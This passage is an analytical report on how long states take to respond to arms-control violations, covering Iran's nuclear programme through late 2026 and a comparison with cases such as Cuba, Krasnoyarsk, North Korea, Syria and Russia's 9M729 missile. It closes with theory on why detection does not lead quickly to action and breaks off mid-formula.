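The attack also took time to prepare. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered it in November 2024 and first set it for the end of April 2025. Israeli aircraft had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024, and Israeli agents had smuggled drones into the country. President Trump had meanwhile given Iran sixty days to agree to a nuclear deal, and Israel struck on the sixty-first day.

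The response time depends almost entirely on where the count begins:

| Starting point | Time until Israel's attack on June 13, 2025 |
|---|---|
| The board's finding, June 12, 2025 | 1 day |
| The IAEA report behind the finding, May 31, 2025 | 13 days |
| Netanyahu's order, November 2024 | About 7 months |
| Iran begins enriching to 60%, April 2021 | 4 years and 2 months |
| The first of the failures in the finding, 2019 | About 6 years |
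| The disclosure of Natanz, August 2002 | 22 years and 10 months |

April 2021 is the best starting point for measuring the delay in responding to the danger that Israel named. Iran announced in advance that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and inspectors confirmed it within days, but the response came 50 months later. Counting from Israel's order in November 2024 measures only how long Israel took to carry out a decision it had already made. That took seven months, close to the six it took over Syria, but Israel had spent years before the order gathering intelligence and training for long-range raids.

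This preparation mattered because warning time had become short. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in less than a week. Turning the uranium into a usable bomb would have taken months longer, but that work is easier to hide. An air force that began planning on the day Iran started its final enrichment would have arrived too late to stop it.

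The attack also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). They still have not seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

### From the June strikes to December 2026

The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. The length of the resulting delay is disputed. Full Fact's *What do we know about the Israel-Iran ceasefire timeline* reports that a leaked Pentagon assessment put the setback at months, which the White House called "flat out wrong". American officials later put it at about two years.

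Such estimates leave out the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA calculates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% on the day Israel attacked, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons, and the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

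The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. UN sanctions then returned through the "snapback" clause of an earlier nuclear deal. When the agency's board demanded in November that Iran account for the uranium, Iran terminated the Cairo agreement.

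Early in 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of the uranium. On February 6 the agency asked for access, but Iran refused, citing the attacks. American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on February 17 and 26, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again.

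This was a much larger war, and the nuclear programme was only one of its targets. The two governments said they were also striking missiles, military infrastructure and security forces, and both called for new leaders in Iran, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026*. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. *Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, records another attack on the site on March 21.

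The IAEA's reports in June 2026 had changed very little since February, as Al-Monitor (2026) noted. Inspectors had no access to the bombed sites before or after the war, so they could report little new. The similarity between the reports is therefore not evidence that the war left the programme unchanged.

A ceasefire began on April 8, and on June 18 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. American officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. American forces struck Iran again on June 26 and July 8 in a dispute over attacks on shipping. Iran stopped carrying out the memorandum in July, and the 60 days ended on August 17 without a final agreement. Washington turned to heavier sanctions.

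The Arms Control Association dates the end of the war to the June memorandum, but the July strikes make that date hard to accept. Hafezi (2026) reported on November 3, in *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*, that the two sides were still far from a deal to end the war. On November 12, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Qatar's mediation had brought no significant progress by November 20.

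The inspectors are in no better position, because they have little access to the sites. On November 13 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It had again seen vehicles at the tunnels. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr that quarter. At the end of the month Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rejected the demands for access and called for condemnation of the strikes, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

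The formal procedure has moved more slowly than it did twenty years ago. The agency's statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. After the 2005 finding, this took 133 days. After the finding of June 2025, the United States, Britain, France and Germany did not propose a resolution to complete this step until September 2026, long after Iran's nuclear sites had been bombed. They said the board had waited "for more than a year" to give Iran further chances to comply, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

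### What the delay cost and what it bought

Critics of the delay argue that it gave Iran time to advance its nuclear programme and harden its sites. Defenders reply that patience led to inspections, limits on enrichment and more than two decades without an Iranian bomb. Much of their case rests on the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow in exchange for sanctions relief. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later.

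The record looks quite different from one period to the next:

| Period | Main measures against Iran | Iran's enrichment | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 – January 2006 | Negotiated suspension | Mostly stopped | Wide, from December 2003 |
| January 2006 – November 2013 | Sanctions and sabotage | From 164 working centrifuges to about 19,000 installed | Mainly declared sites |
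| January 2016 – mid-2019 | The 2015 deal | At most 3.67%, with a stock of 300 kg | The widest Iran has allowed |
| Mid-2019 – June 2025 | American sanctions and sabotage | From 3.67% to 60% | Much narrower after February 2021 |
| Since June 2025 | Air strikes and sanctions | Unknown | None at the bombed sites |

The critics are clearly right about hardening. After outsiders exposed Natanz, Iran moved from the shallow halls there to a mountain at Fordow. After a 2020 explosion at Natanz that it blamed on sabotage, Iran announced a replacement centrifuge hall deep inside a nearby mountain. Diplomats think the new Isfahan plant is also in a tunnel. Uranium can be shipped abroad and centrifuges can be stored, but tunnels in a mountain are permanent for practical purposes. The 2015 deal stopped enrichment at Fordow for a time but left the tunnels in place, and Iran was enriching there again by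 late 2019.

The argument that slow responses caused the growth in enrichment is weaker. Iran added most of its centrifuges between 2006 and 2013, while the Security Council was tightening sanctions, and it produced all of its 60% uranium after the United States had abandoned a working agreement. Iran's rivals had acted in both periods, but their measures were too weak, or took effect too slowly, to stop the centrifuges.

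The defenders have good evidence from the two periods of negotiated limits. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised work on a weapon in autumn 2003, just as the first suspension began, mainly because of international pressure. The halt came little more than a year after Natanz was disclosed, so the most effective early response was also quick. But the absence of a bomb is weaker evidence than the defenders suggest, because Iran may have preferred to stay just short of one. In that case, the delay achieved little that Iran would not have conceded anyway. Nobody can know whether an attack on Natanz in 2003 would have ended the programme or driven all of it underground, out of the inspectors' sight.

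Waiting helped Iran's rivals when Iran accepted limits in exchange, roughly from 2003 to 2005 and from 2016 to 2019. In most of the other years they gained little from waiting, while Iran built facilities underground. The strikes wrecked the plants, which sanctions could not do, but they also left inspectors unable to track the uranium. Until June 2025 the IAEA could account for Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium almost to the kilogram, but eighteen months later it cannot confirm where any of it is.

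## How fast have states answered other violations?

Syria's reactor drew a response in six months, while Iran's plants continued for years, but both cases come from one region and involve largely the same governments. Across a wider set of cases, states have taken between three days and six years to respond to a violation.

In the table below, response time ends with the first step that stopped the activity or imposed a material penalty on the violator. Protests, formal findings and votes of concern don't count. Iran's suspension of enrichment in October 2003 therefore counts as a response. It came 14 months after Natanz was exposed and long before the first UN sanctions. "Treaty" means that the violator broke a binding agreement, "assurance" that it broke a promise, and "red line" that it crossed a limit another government had declared on its own.

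| Case | What the violator broke | Start of violation | Credible evidence | First serious response | Detection time | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Assurance, red line | September 15, 1962 | October 15, 1962 | Naval quarantine, October 24, 1962 | 30 days | 9 days | Soviet withdrawal, in return for concessions |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Treaty | First half of 1981 | July 1983 | Soviet halt to construction, October 1987 | 2–2.5 years | 51 months | Soviet admission in 1989 |
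| North Korea's plutonium | Treaty | May 1992 | September 1992 | Agreement to freeze production, October 1994 | 4 months | 25 months | Freeze until late 2002 |
| North Korea's enrichment | Treaty, assurance | About 2000 | Summer 2002 | Cut-off of fuel oil, November 2002 | About 2 years | About 4 months | North Korean bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran's Natanz plant | Treaty (related breaches) | About 2001 | August 2002 | Suspension, October 2003; sanctions, December 2006 | 1–2 years | 14 months; 52 months | Growth in enrichment until the 2025 strikes |
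| Syria's reactor | Treaty | 2001 | March 2007 | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | 68 months | 6 months | Destruction of the reactor |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Treaty | Late 2000s | 2013 | US suspension of the treaty, February 2019 | About 5 years | About 6 years | End of the treaty; Russia kept the missiles |
| Chemical attack, Ghouta | Treaty, red line | August 21, 2013 | Same day | Supervised destruction of weapons, October 6, 2013 | Hours | 46 days | Removal of the declared stockpile |
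| Chemical attack, Khan Shaykhun | Treaty | April 4, 2017 | Same day | US missile strike, April 7, 2017 | Hours | 3 days | Further chemical attacks |
| Chemical attack, Douma | Treaty | April 7, 2018 | Same day | US, British and French strikes, April 14, 2018 | Hours | 7 days | One later attack, by the American account |

### Cuba: nine days, after three weeks of preparation

No arms treaty barred the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had warned against it on September 4 and 13, 1962, and on September 11 Moscow had publicly said it had no need for missile sites outside its own territory. In his speech of October 22, reprinted in the CIA's *Presidential Statements Concerning Cuba Before the Discovery of the Missiles* (2005), Kennedy relied heavily on those warnings and on the broken assurances, though he also cited the UN Charter and an inter-American defence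 pact.

The first medium-range missiles reached the port of Mariel on September 15, according to *The Cuban Missile*. American analysts identified them a month later, on photographs that a U-2 spy plane had taken the day before. The United States caused much of this delay itself, as Holland (2005) shows in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. Fear of an incident, which can slow a government's response, in this case slowed the search for evidence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy feared the uproar if Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles brought down a plane, and on September 10 they pressed the CIA to keep its flights offshore or over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The missiles went to the west, where no U-2 took photographs for 45 days.

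An agent's report dated September 7 described secret work near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, and by late September CIA officers had matched it with refugees' accounts of large missiles on the road. If that was already credible evidence, the response took about four weeks. But October 15 is the better date to count from, because the agent's report did little more than show the pilots where to look.

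Kennedy saw the photographs on October 16, debated in secret for six days, announced a naval "quarantine" on October 22 and began enforcing it on October 24. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had met the Joint Chiefs on October 1 to discuss when they might have to act against Cuba, and the Atlantic Fleet began preparing a blockade force two days later. Many ships were already at sea on exercises. The nine-day response therefore depended on three weeks of preparation, 12 days of which came before anyone had recognised a missile site.

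Holland estimates that if the discovery had come a week to ten days later, analysts would have judged some of the missiles ready to fire. By that estimate, the missiles were ready 37 to 40 days after the first ones landed. Detecting them and imposing the quarantine took 39 days, so it is unclear which came first. The quarantine also did nothing about missiles already on the island. According to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Kennedy told his advisers on October 26 that only an attack seemed likely to remove them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw them on October 28 in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret one that it would take its own missiles out of Turkey. So negotiation could still remove missiles that were ready to fire. Holland thinks a later discovery might have forced Kennedy to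 make the Turkish concession openly.

### Krasnoyarsk: six years over a radar everyone could see

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could guide a nationwide defence. Such radars take years to build, so the other side would have a long warning of an illegal one.

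In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a Soviet radar about half-built near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. From the pace of construction at similar sites, CIA analysts estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. They thought the exterior could be complete by 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* gave 1987 as the year the radar would start operating.

President Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet radar in Siberia "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, and that the United States was still keeping its own obligations (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later the administration dropped the word "almost", according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, citing Soviet violations in general, but he did not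 do the same with the ABM Treaty.

American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how much it mattered. Some Pentagon officials saw it as the start of a national missile defence. CIA officials thought it could be used for early warning, and The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that they doubted it would survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that one huge, exposed radar of disputed purpose changed very little when the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines. That argument has held up well. The CIA later concluded internally that the Soviets had put the radar in the wrong place to save money and stay near transport links, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours*.

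Moscow officially claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, but Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, privately wrote that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction in October 1987, a month after letting members of Congress visit the site. His ministers then advised him to hold out for something in exchange. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the Soviets offered in July 1988 to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. A month later, over lunch, their negotiator conceded that the radar was in the wrong location and offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

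Washington was meanwhile debating whether to call the radar a "material breach", the legal step that would let it suspend all or part of the treaty. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* prepared Reagan for a meeting on the question in July 1988. His advisers were split. The paper attached to the memorandum said that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty and that the government had "no specific programmatic responses" it wanted to take. One argument against escalation was that four years had already passed since the discovery.

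The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon study of possible responses was due on November 1, a week before the presidential election. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that on January 18, 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding. That October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Moscow had already agreed to dismantle it.

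The United States lost little by responding slowly to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The radar never operated, and a national missile defence would have needed many more radars and interceptors, all of them visible. Moscow probably gave way in the end because Gorbachev wanted better relations, with added pressure from the American refusal to sign a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. It is hard to say that any faster measure would have worked, because nobody in Washington had one to propose.

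### North Korea: a slow bargain and a fast penalty

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992 and declared in May that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. By September the inspectors had found from samples that it had separated plutonium several times, and so had made more than it admitted. Detection took four months counting from the declaration, or about three years counting from the first undeclared separation, around 1989. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, which was the most China would support.

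Little then happened for a year. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, which destroyed much of the evidence of past production and put enough plutonium for several bombs within reach. Within six weeks the Clinton administration was drafting sanctions, reviewing a plan to bomb the site and sending reinforcements to South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with a provisional freeze. The Agreed Framework of October 1994 formalized the freeze in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement stopped plutonium production for eight years but left the plutonium from before 1992 unexplained.

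In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was also buying equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. The CIA estimated that the effort had begun about two years earlier. Enrichment violated North Korea's 1992 declaration with South Korea, and Washington held that it also violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Agreed Framework. An American envoy confronted officials in Pyongyang in October. In November, the consortium that supplied the fuel oil cut off deliveries, a decision the United States shared with Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

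The response took only four months, but the result was terrible. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003, extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. The enrichment effort also continued, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. Cutting off the oil had punished North Korea for enrichment, which was years from producing anything, and given up the freeze on its plutonium, which was ready to extract. Defenders of the decision reply that North Korea was cheating anyway and might have abandoned the freeze when it suited. They may be right, but the United States had no plan to stop the plutonium work once the freeze ended.

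### Russia's 9M729: about six years, and the missiles stayed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia probably began developing one in secret by the mid-2000s and began testing it late in that decade.

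Russia used an exception in the treaty to hide its violation. A country could test a missile of the forbidden range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal on its own, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile before they could report a violation.

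The United States began raising the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally declared a violation in 2014. Russia denied everything and kept asking for details. Coats describes the requests as an effort to learn how the Americans had found out. Moscow acknowledged that the missile existed only after Washington published its name in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was legal. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without result.

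By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the 9M729 missile. President Trump decided that October to withdraw from the INF treaty, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left in August. It had already imposed trade restrictions on the missile's makers in December 2017, and the response time is about a year shorter if counted to that date. Coats thought Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it built its own force. If so, the years of meetings served that aim. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build similar missiles but did not remove any of Russia's. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country.

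### Syria's chemical attacks: three days, seven days, 46 days

A gas attack is quickly apparent, so detection took hours in all three Syrian cases. Syria had joined the 1925 treaty against using poison gas, and President Barack Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line" in August 2012. On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. American ships with cruise missiles were already in the Mediterranean. But on August 29 the British parliament voted against joining a strike, and two days later Obama said he would ask Congress first. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on September 14, and destruction of the equipment began on October 6.

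The White House had already concluded in June 2013 that Syria had used sarin on a small scale, and had answered by promising the rebels more help. Measured from that finding, the response to a crossed red line took nearly four months.

The United States struck Syria less than three days after Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017. President Trump consulted neither Congress nor allied parliaments before two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at the airfield the planes had used. A year later, the United States, Britain and France took a week to respond after chlorine killed more than 40 people in Douma. Leaders did not wait for inspectors in either case. A joint UN inquiry blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun six months after the strike, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did not blame Syria for Douma until January 2023.

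The 2013 agreement was the slowest of the three responses but achieved the most. It removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria, while the 2017 strike damaged an airfield that was back in use within days. But Syria secretly kept some of its weapons, which was another violation, and the attack of April 2017 exposed this after about three and a half years.

### What the fast answers had in common

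In every response that took less than half a year, leaders already had a measure they were willing to use. Kennedy had a fleet at sea, Trump had destroyers off Syria, and the fuel consortium could cancel its next shipment. Responses were slower in the Krasnoyarsk case, where no agency could name a response it wanted, and in the 9M729 case, where the United States had no comparable missile to deploy because it had kept the treaty.

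Choosing small measures also helped states act quickly. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, but he chose a naval quarantine. The 2017 strike hit one airfield. The 1994 plan to bomb North Korea's reactor, which might have started a war within artillery range of Seoul, was never carried out. But a small measure may leave the violation in place, as the quarantine did until Khrushchev backed down.

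A visible deadline matters less consistently. One pushed Kennedy to act in 1962 and Israel in 2007. The effect is clearest in the North Korean case, where the same governments that had delayed for a year acted in six weeks once the fuel rods started coming out. Yet Trump acted without a deadline in 2017, and Washington showed little alarm as the Krasnoyarsk radar neared its expected completion date, because a finished radar on its own threatened nobody.

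Needing partners delayed action. The Syrian attacks come close to a controlled comparison, because the same government used gas each time and American missiles were always within range. Obama sought support from two legislatures and took 46 days. Trump took three days when he acted alone and seven when he acted with two allies. Russia's offer explains some of the difference, since without it Obama might have struck in September or, if Congress had refused, not at all. In the nuclear cases, the partners included Russia and China on the Security Council, and involving them stretched the responses to North Korea and Iran over years.

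An opponent's weakness only partly explains how fast states responded. Syria was weak and drew fast strikes, but the quickest response outside Syria was against the Soviet Union in Cuba. American forces were much stronger around Cuba, and the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, so local strength may explain response times better than overall strength. Only three of the ten cases involved two established nuclear powers, as an exposure agreement between the United States and China would. Those responses took nine days, 51 months and about six years, and the two slow ones were to treaty violations.

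### What the table leaves out

Ten cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and these ten are famous partly because they went badly or nearly did. They don't include compliance questions that diplomats settled quietly in a few weeks.

The record also omits violations that nobody found, which would have the longest detection times. Even with daily photography of Cuba, American analysts recognised only afterwards that vans for nuclear warheads had been at San Cristóbal by October 23, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. They also missed a warhead base beside a runway where American paratroopers would have landed in an invasion. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before a defector revealed its size in 1989.

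Several of the dates are uncertain. The start date for work at Krasnoyarsk is an estimate based on other radars, and Coats dated the first 9M729 tests only to the "late 2000s". The dates of credible evidence mostly come from the governments that held it, and they have reason to give late dates, since earlier ones would make their responses look slower.

The table also contains only accusations that proved right or that most governments accept. In his 1984 report, Reagan said that Soviet nuclear tests had "likely" exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. By 1988 Congress's technical advisers had concluded that the measurements were consistent with the limit. A quick response to the 1984 accusation would have punished the Soviet Union for something it had probably not done.

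## Why does knowing not lead quickly to acting?

In 1960, American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how to detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, thought detection was only half the problem. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless the state also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes a warning from Iklé's 1961 article that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

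Iklé considered four kinds of reaction. World opinion might turn against the violator, but he thought it had little force because "memory is so short." The injured state might react politically, for instance with sanctions, unless its long-term policies mattered more to it than a past violation. It might take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it might build up its forces beyond that point.

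Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent, because a violator who expects nothing worse has little to lose. Suppose cheating brings a gain G and the other side detects it with probability p. If a detected violator only returns to where it started, it gains (1 − p)G on average by cheating, which is more than zero unless detection is certain. Adding a penalty P deters the violator only if pP is greater than (1 − p)G. The penalty must therefore exceed a ninth of the gain if the chance of detection is 90%, and the whole gain if the chance is 50%. A slow response weakens deterrence further, because the violator keeps its gain in the meantime and may become strong enough to resist the penalty.

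Iklé therefore put more faith in measures that go beyond restoration. But these require what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. That state therefore has the most reason to delay the measures most likely to deter cheating.

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with their own inspectors or commissions, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for several of them. Yet he found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Some old responses also no longer made sense. If Russia cheated on the biological weapons ban, for example, the United States was not going to rebuild the biological arsenal it had given up in 1969.

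### Proving a violation to others

A government often needs better evidence to persuade others than to convince itself, which prolongs the confirmation stage. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan but could not persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Such failures made allies more sceptical of the next accusation. Roberts adds that other governments must find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

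International inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA increasingly relies on information from outside parties, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the agency would lose credibility if it did not vet this material rigorously. Vetting takes time, and the accused state can prolong it. Schulte's *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* quotes the agency's head as reporting that non-cooperation had "severely impeded" the investigation of Syria.

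Governments may also keep good evidence secret to protect their sources. Once a violator learns how its rival found out, it can replace mobile phones with couriers, build underground or imprison the informant. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, by political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes the drawbacks of both secrecy and disclosure. In 2019, American officials accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without releasing evidence, and Russia dismissed the charge as groundless. When Kennedy published detailed photographs of the missiles in Cuba, he damaged American intelligence sources and methods.

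Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that international organisations can ease the problem if they are equipped to analyse and act on secret material. In *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), Acton considers sharing intelligence with them essential to verification, but risky for both inspectors and spies. Sharing shortens the delay only if the organisation can act, or persuade others to act, without showing them the evidence.

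A government sometimes prefers to keep a rival's violation secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that news of a violation can persuade other states that cheating is common and carries little shame, and can frighten a neighbour into arming itself. From declassified documents, they conclude that American leaders concealed nuclear violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and would lead others to break the rules. The leaders usually shared what they knew when they thought they could still reverse the programme. A long silence may therefore mean that a government has given up on stopping the violator.

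### Ambiguous and gradual violations

When a technology has both civilian and military uses, a state accused of a violation can offer an innocent explanation, which its rival has to rule out before acting. A laboratory growing dangerous bacteria may be developing a vaccine, whereas a nuclear explosion is plainly a test. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both kinds of use, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Lawyers and technical experts can keep the dispute going for years. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained in 1983 that quibbles over technical and legal trivia had taken over the American debate on Soviet violations, when he thought the real issue was the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

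Gradual violations cause delay even when the facts are clear, because each step may be too small to justify going to war or abandoning a treaty. Iran, for example, added centrifuges a few hundred at a time. Waiting can also be rational. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state developing nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect information. If the two cannot reach a deal, the watching state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. This avoids a war over a programme that might have failed anyway, but the state may misjudge how close the weapon is, and so either be surprised by a bomb or attack when the weapon was not imminent.

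### Reasons leaders hesitate

Consultation with allies delays the decision most when the violation threatens some partners much more than others. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's bomb programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Some permanent members of the Security Council came to care more about resuming the oil trade with Iraq than about disarming it.

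Hope for a diplomatic settlement can delay both sides. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. Because a late deal has to be more generous, a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. Iran's suspension in 2003 and its deal in 2015 roughly fit this pattern. A state trying to stop a rival's programme may therefore get worse terms if it is known for its patience.

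Iklé, writing as the superpowers were acquiring the means to destroy each other, put great weight on the fear of retaliation. Roberts thought force had become more usable by 2001 because the worst violators were weak states. Neither the United States nor China is weak, so in an agreement between them, fear of retaliation would again discourage a response.

Competing priorities take up leaders' attention and forces. President Bush was already fighting two wars when he learned of Syria's reactor. A government may also want the violator's help with something else, such as trade or another negotiation, and new reasons not to raise the violation can keep arising.

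### Preparation, and which delays can overlap

Besides political hesitation, states face operational delays from finding the target, designing a weapon, moving forces and protecting their own population. These delays continue until a measure succeeds. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* identifies the first attempted attack on a nuclear plant as a 1942 British commando raid on the Norsk Hydro works in German-occupied Norway. The plant made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. The raid failed, and the Allies had to attack the plant several more times.

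| Cause of delay | Stage it prolongs | Kind | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Confirmation | Operational, though leaders set the standard | Planning and military preparation |
| Protection of sources | Confirmation, decision | Political | Preparation, private talks with a few allies |
| Ambiguous or gradual violation | Confirmation, decision | Political | Closer monitoring, preparation |
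| Consultation with allies | Decision | Political | Preparation, at some risk of leaks |
| Hope for a settlement | Decision | Political | Preparation, unless its discovery would end the talks |
| Fear of retaliation | Decision, preparation | Both | Strengthening defences |
| Competing priorities | Decision, preparation | Both | Little, if other tasks need the same people or forces |
| Military preparation | Preparation, execution | Operational | Almost everything before the final order |

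Doing the steps at the same time can save more time than speeding up any one of them. Suppose confirmation takes two months, consultation three and preparation four. They take nine months in sequence, but only four if all three start together. Cutting preparation to two months would then save only one more month, because consultation would still take three.

Leaders want the evidence before they give the final order, so that step is harder to overlap with the others. Secrecy also limits how much work can happen at once because, as in the Syrian case, each additional person involved could leak it.

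### Attacking on suspicion

Uncertainty does not always make states slower to act. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a state that could shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

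Fast attacks that do the attacker little harm risk hitting innocent states, as a simplified version of the rival's choice shows. Suppose an attack does harm C to the rival and prevents harm L if the rival's suspicion is correct. Attacking is then worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds C/L. If C is half of L, the rival needs to be more than 50% sure. If C is a tenth of L, the threshold is 10%, and nine out of ten states attacked at that level of suspicion would be innocent.

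Complete transparency would seem to solve this problem, yet states regularly refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the refusal with a model in which one state could arm in secret and the other can offer it concessions not to. The deal must first make cheating unattractive:

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλG − k

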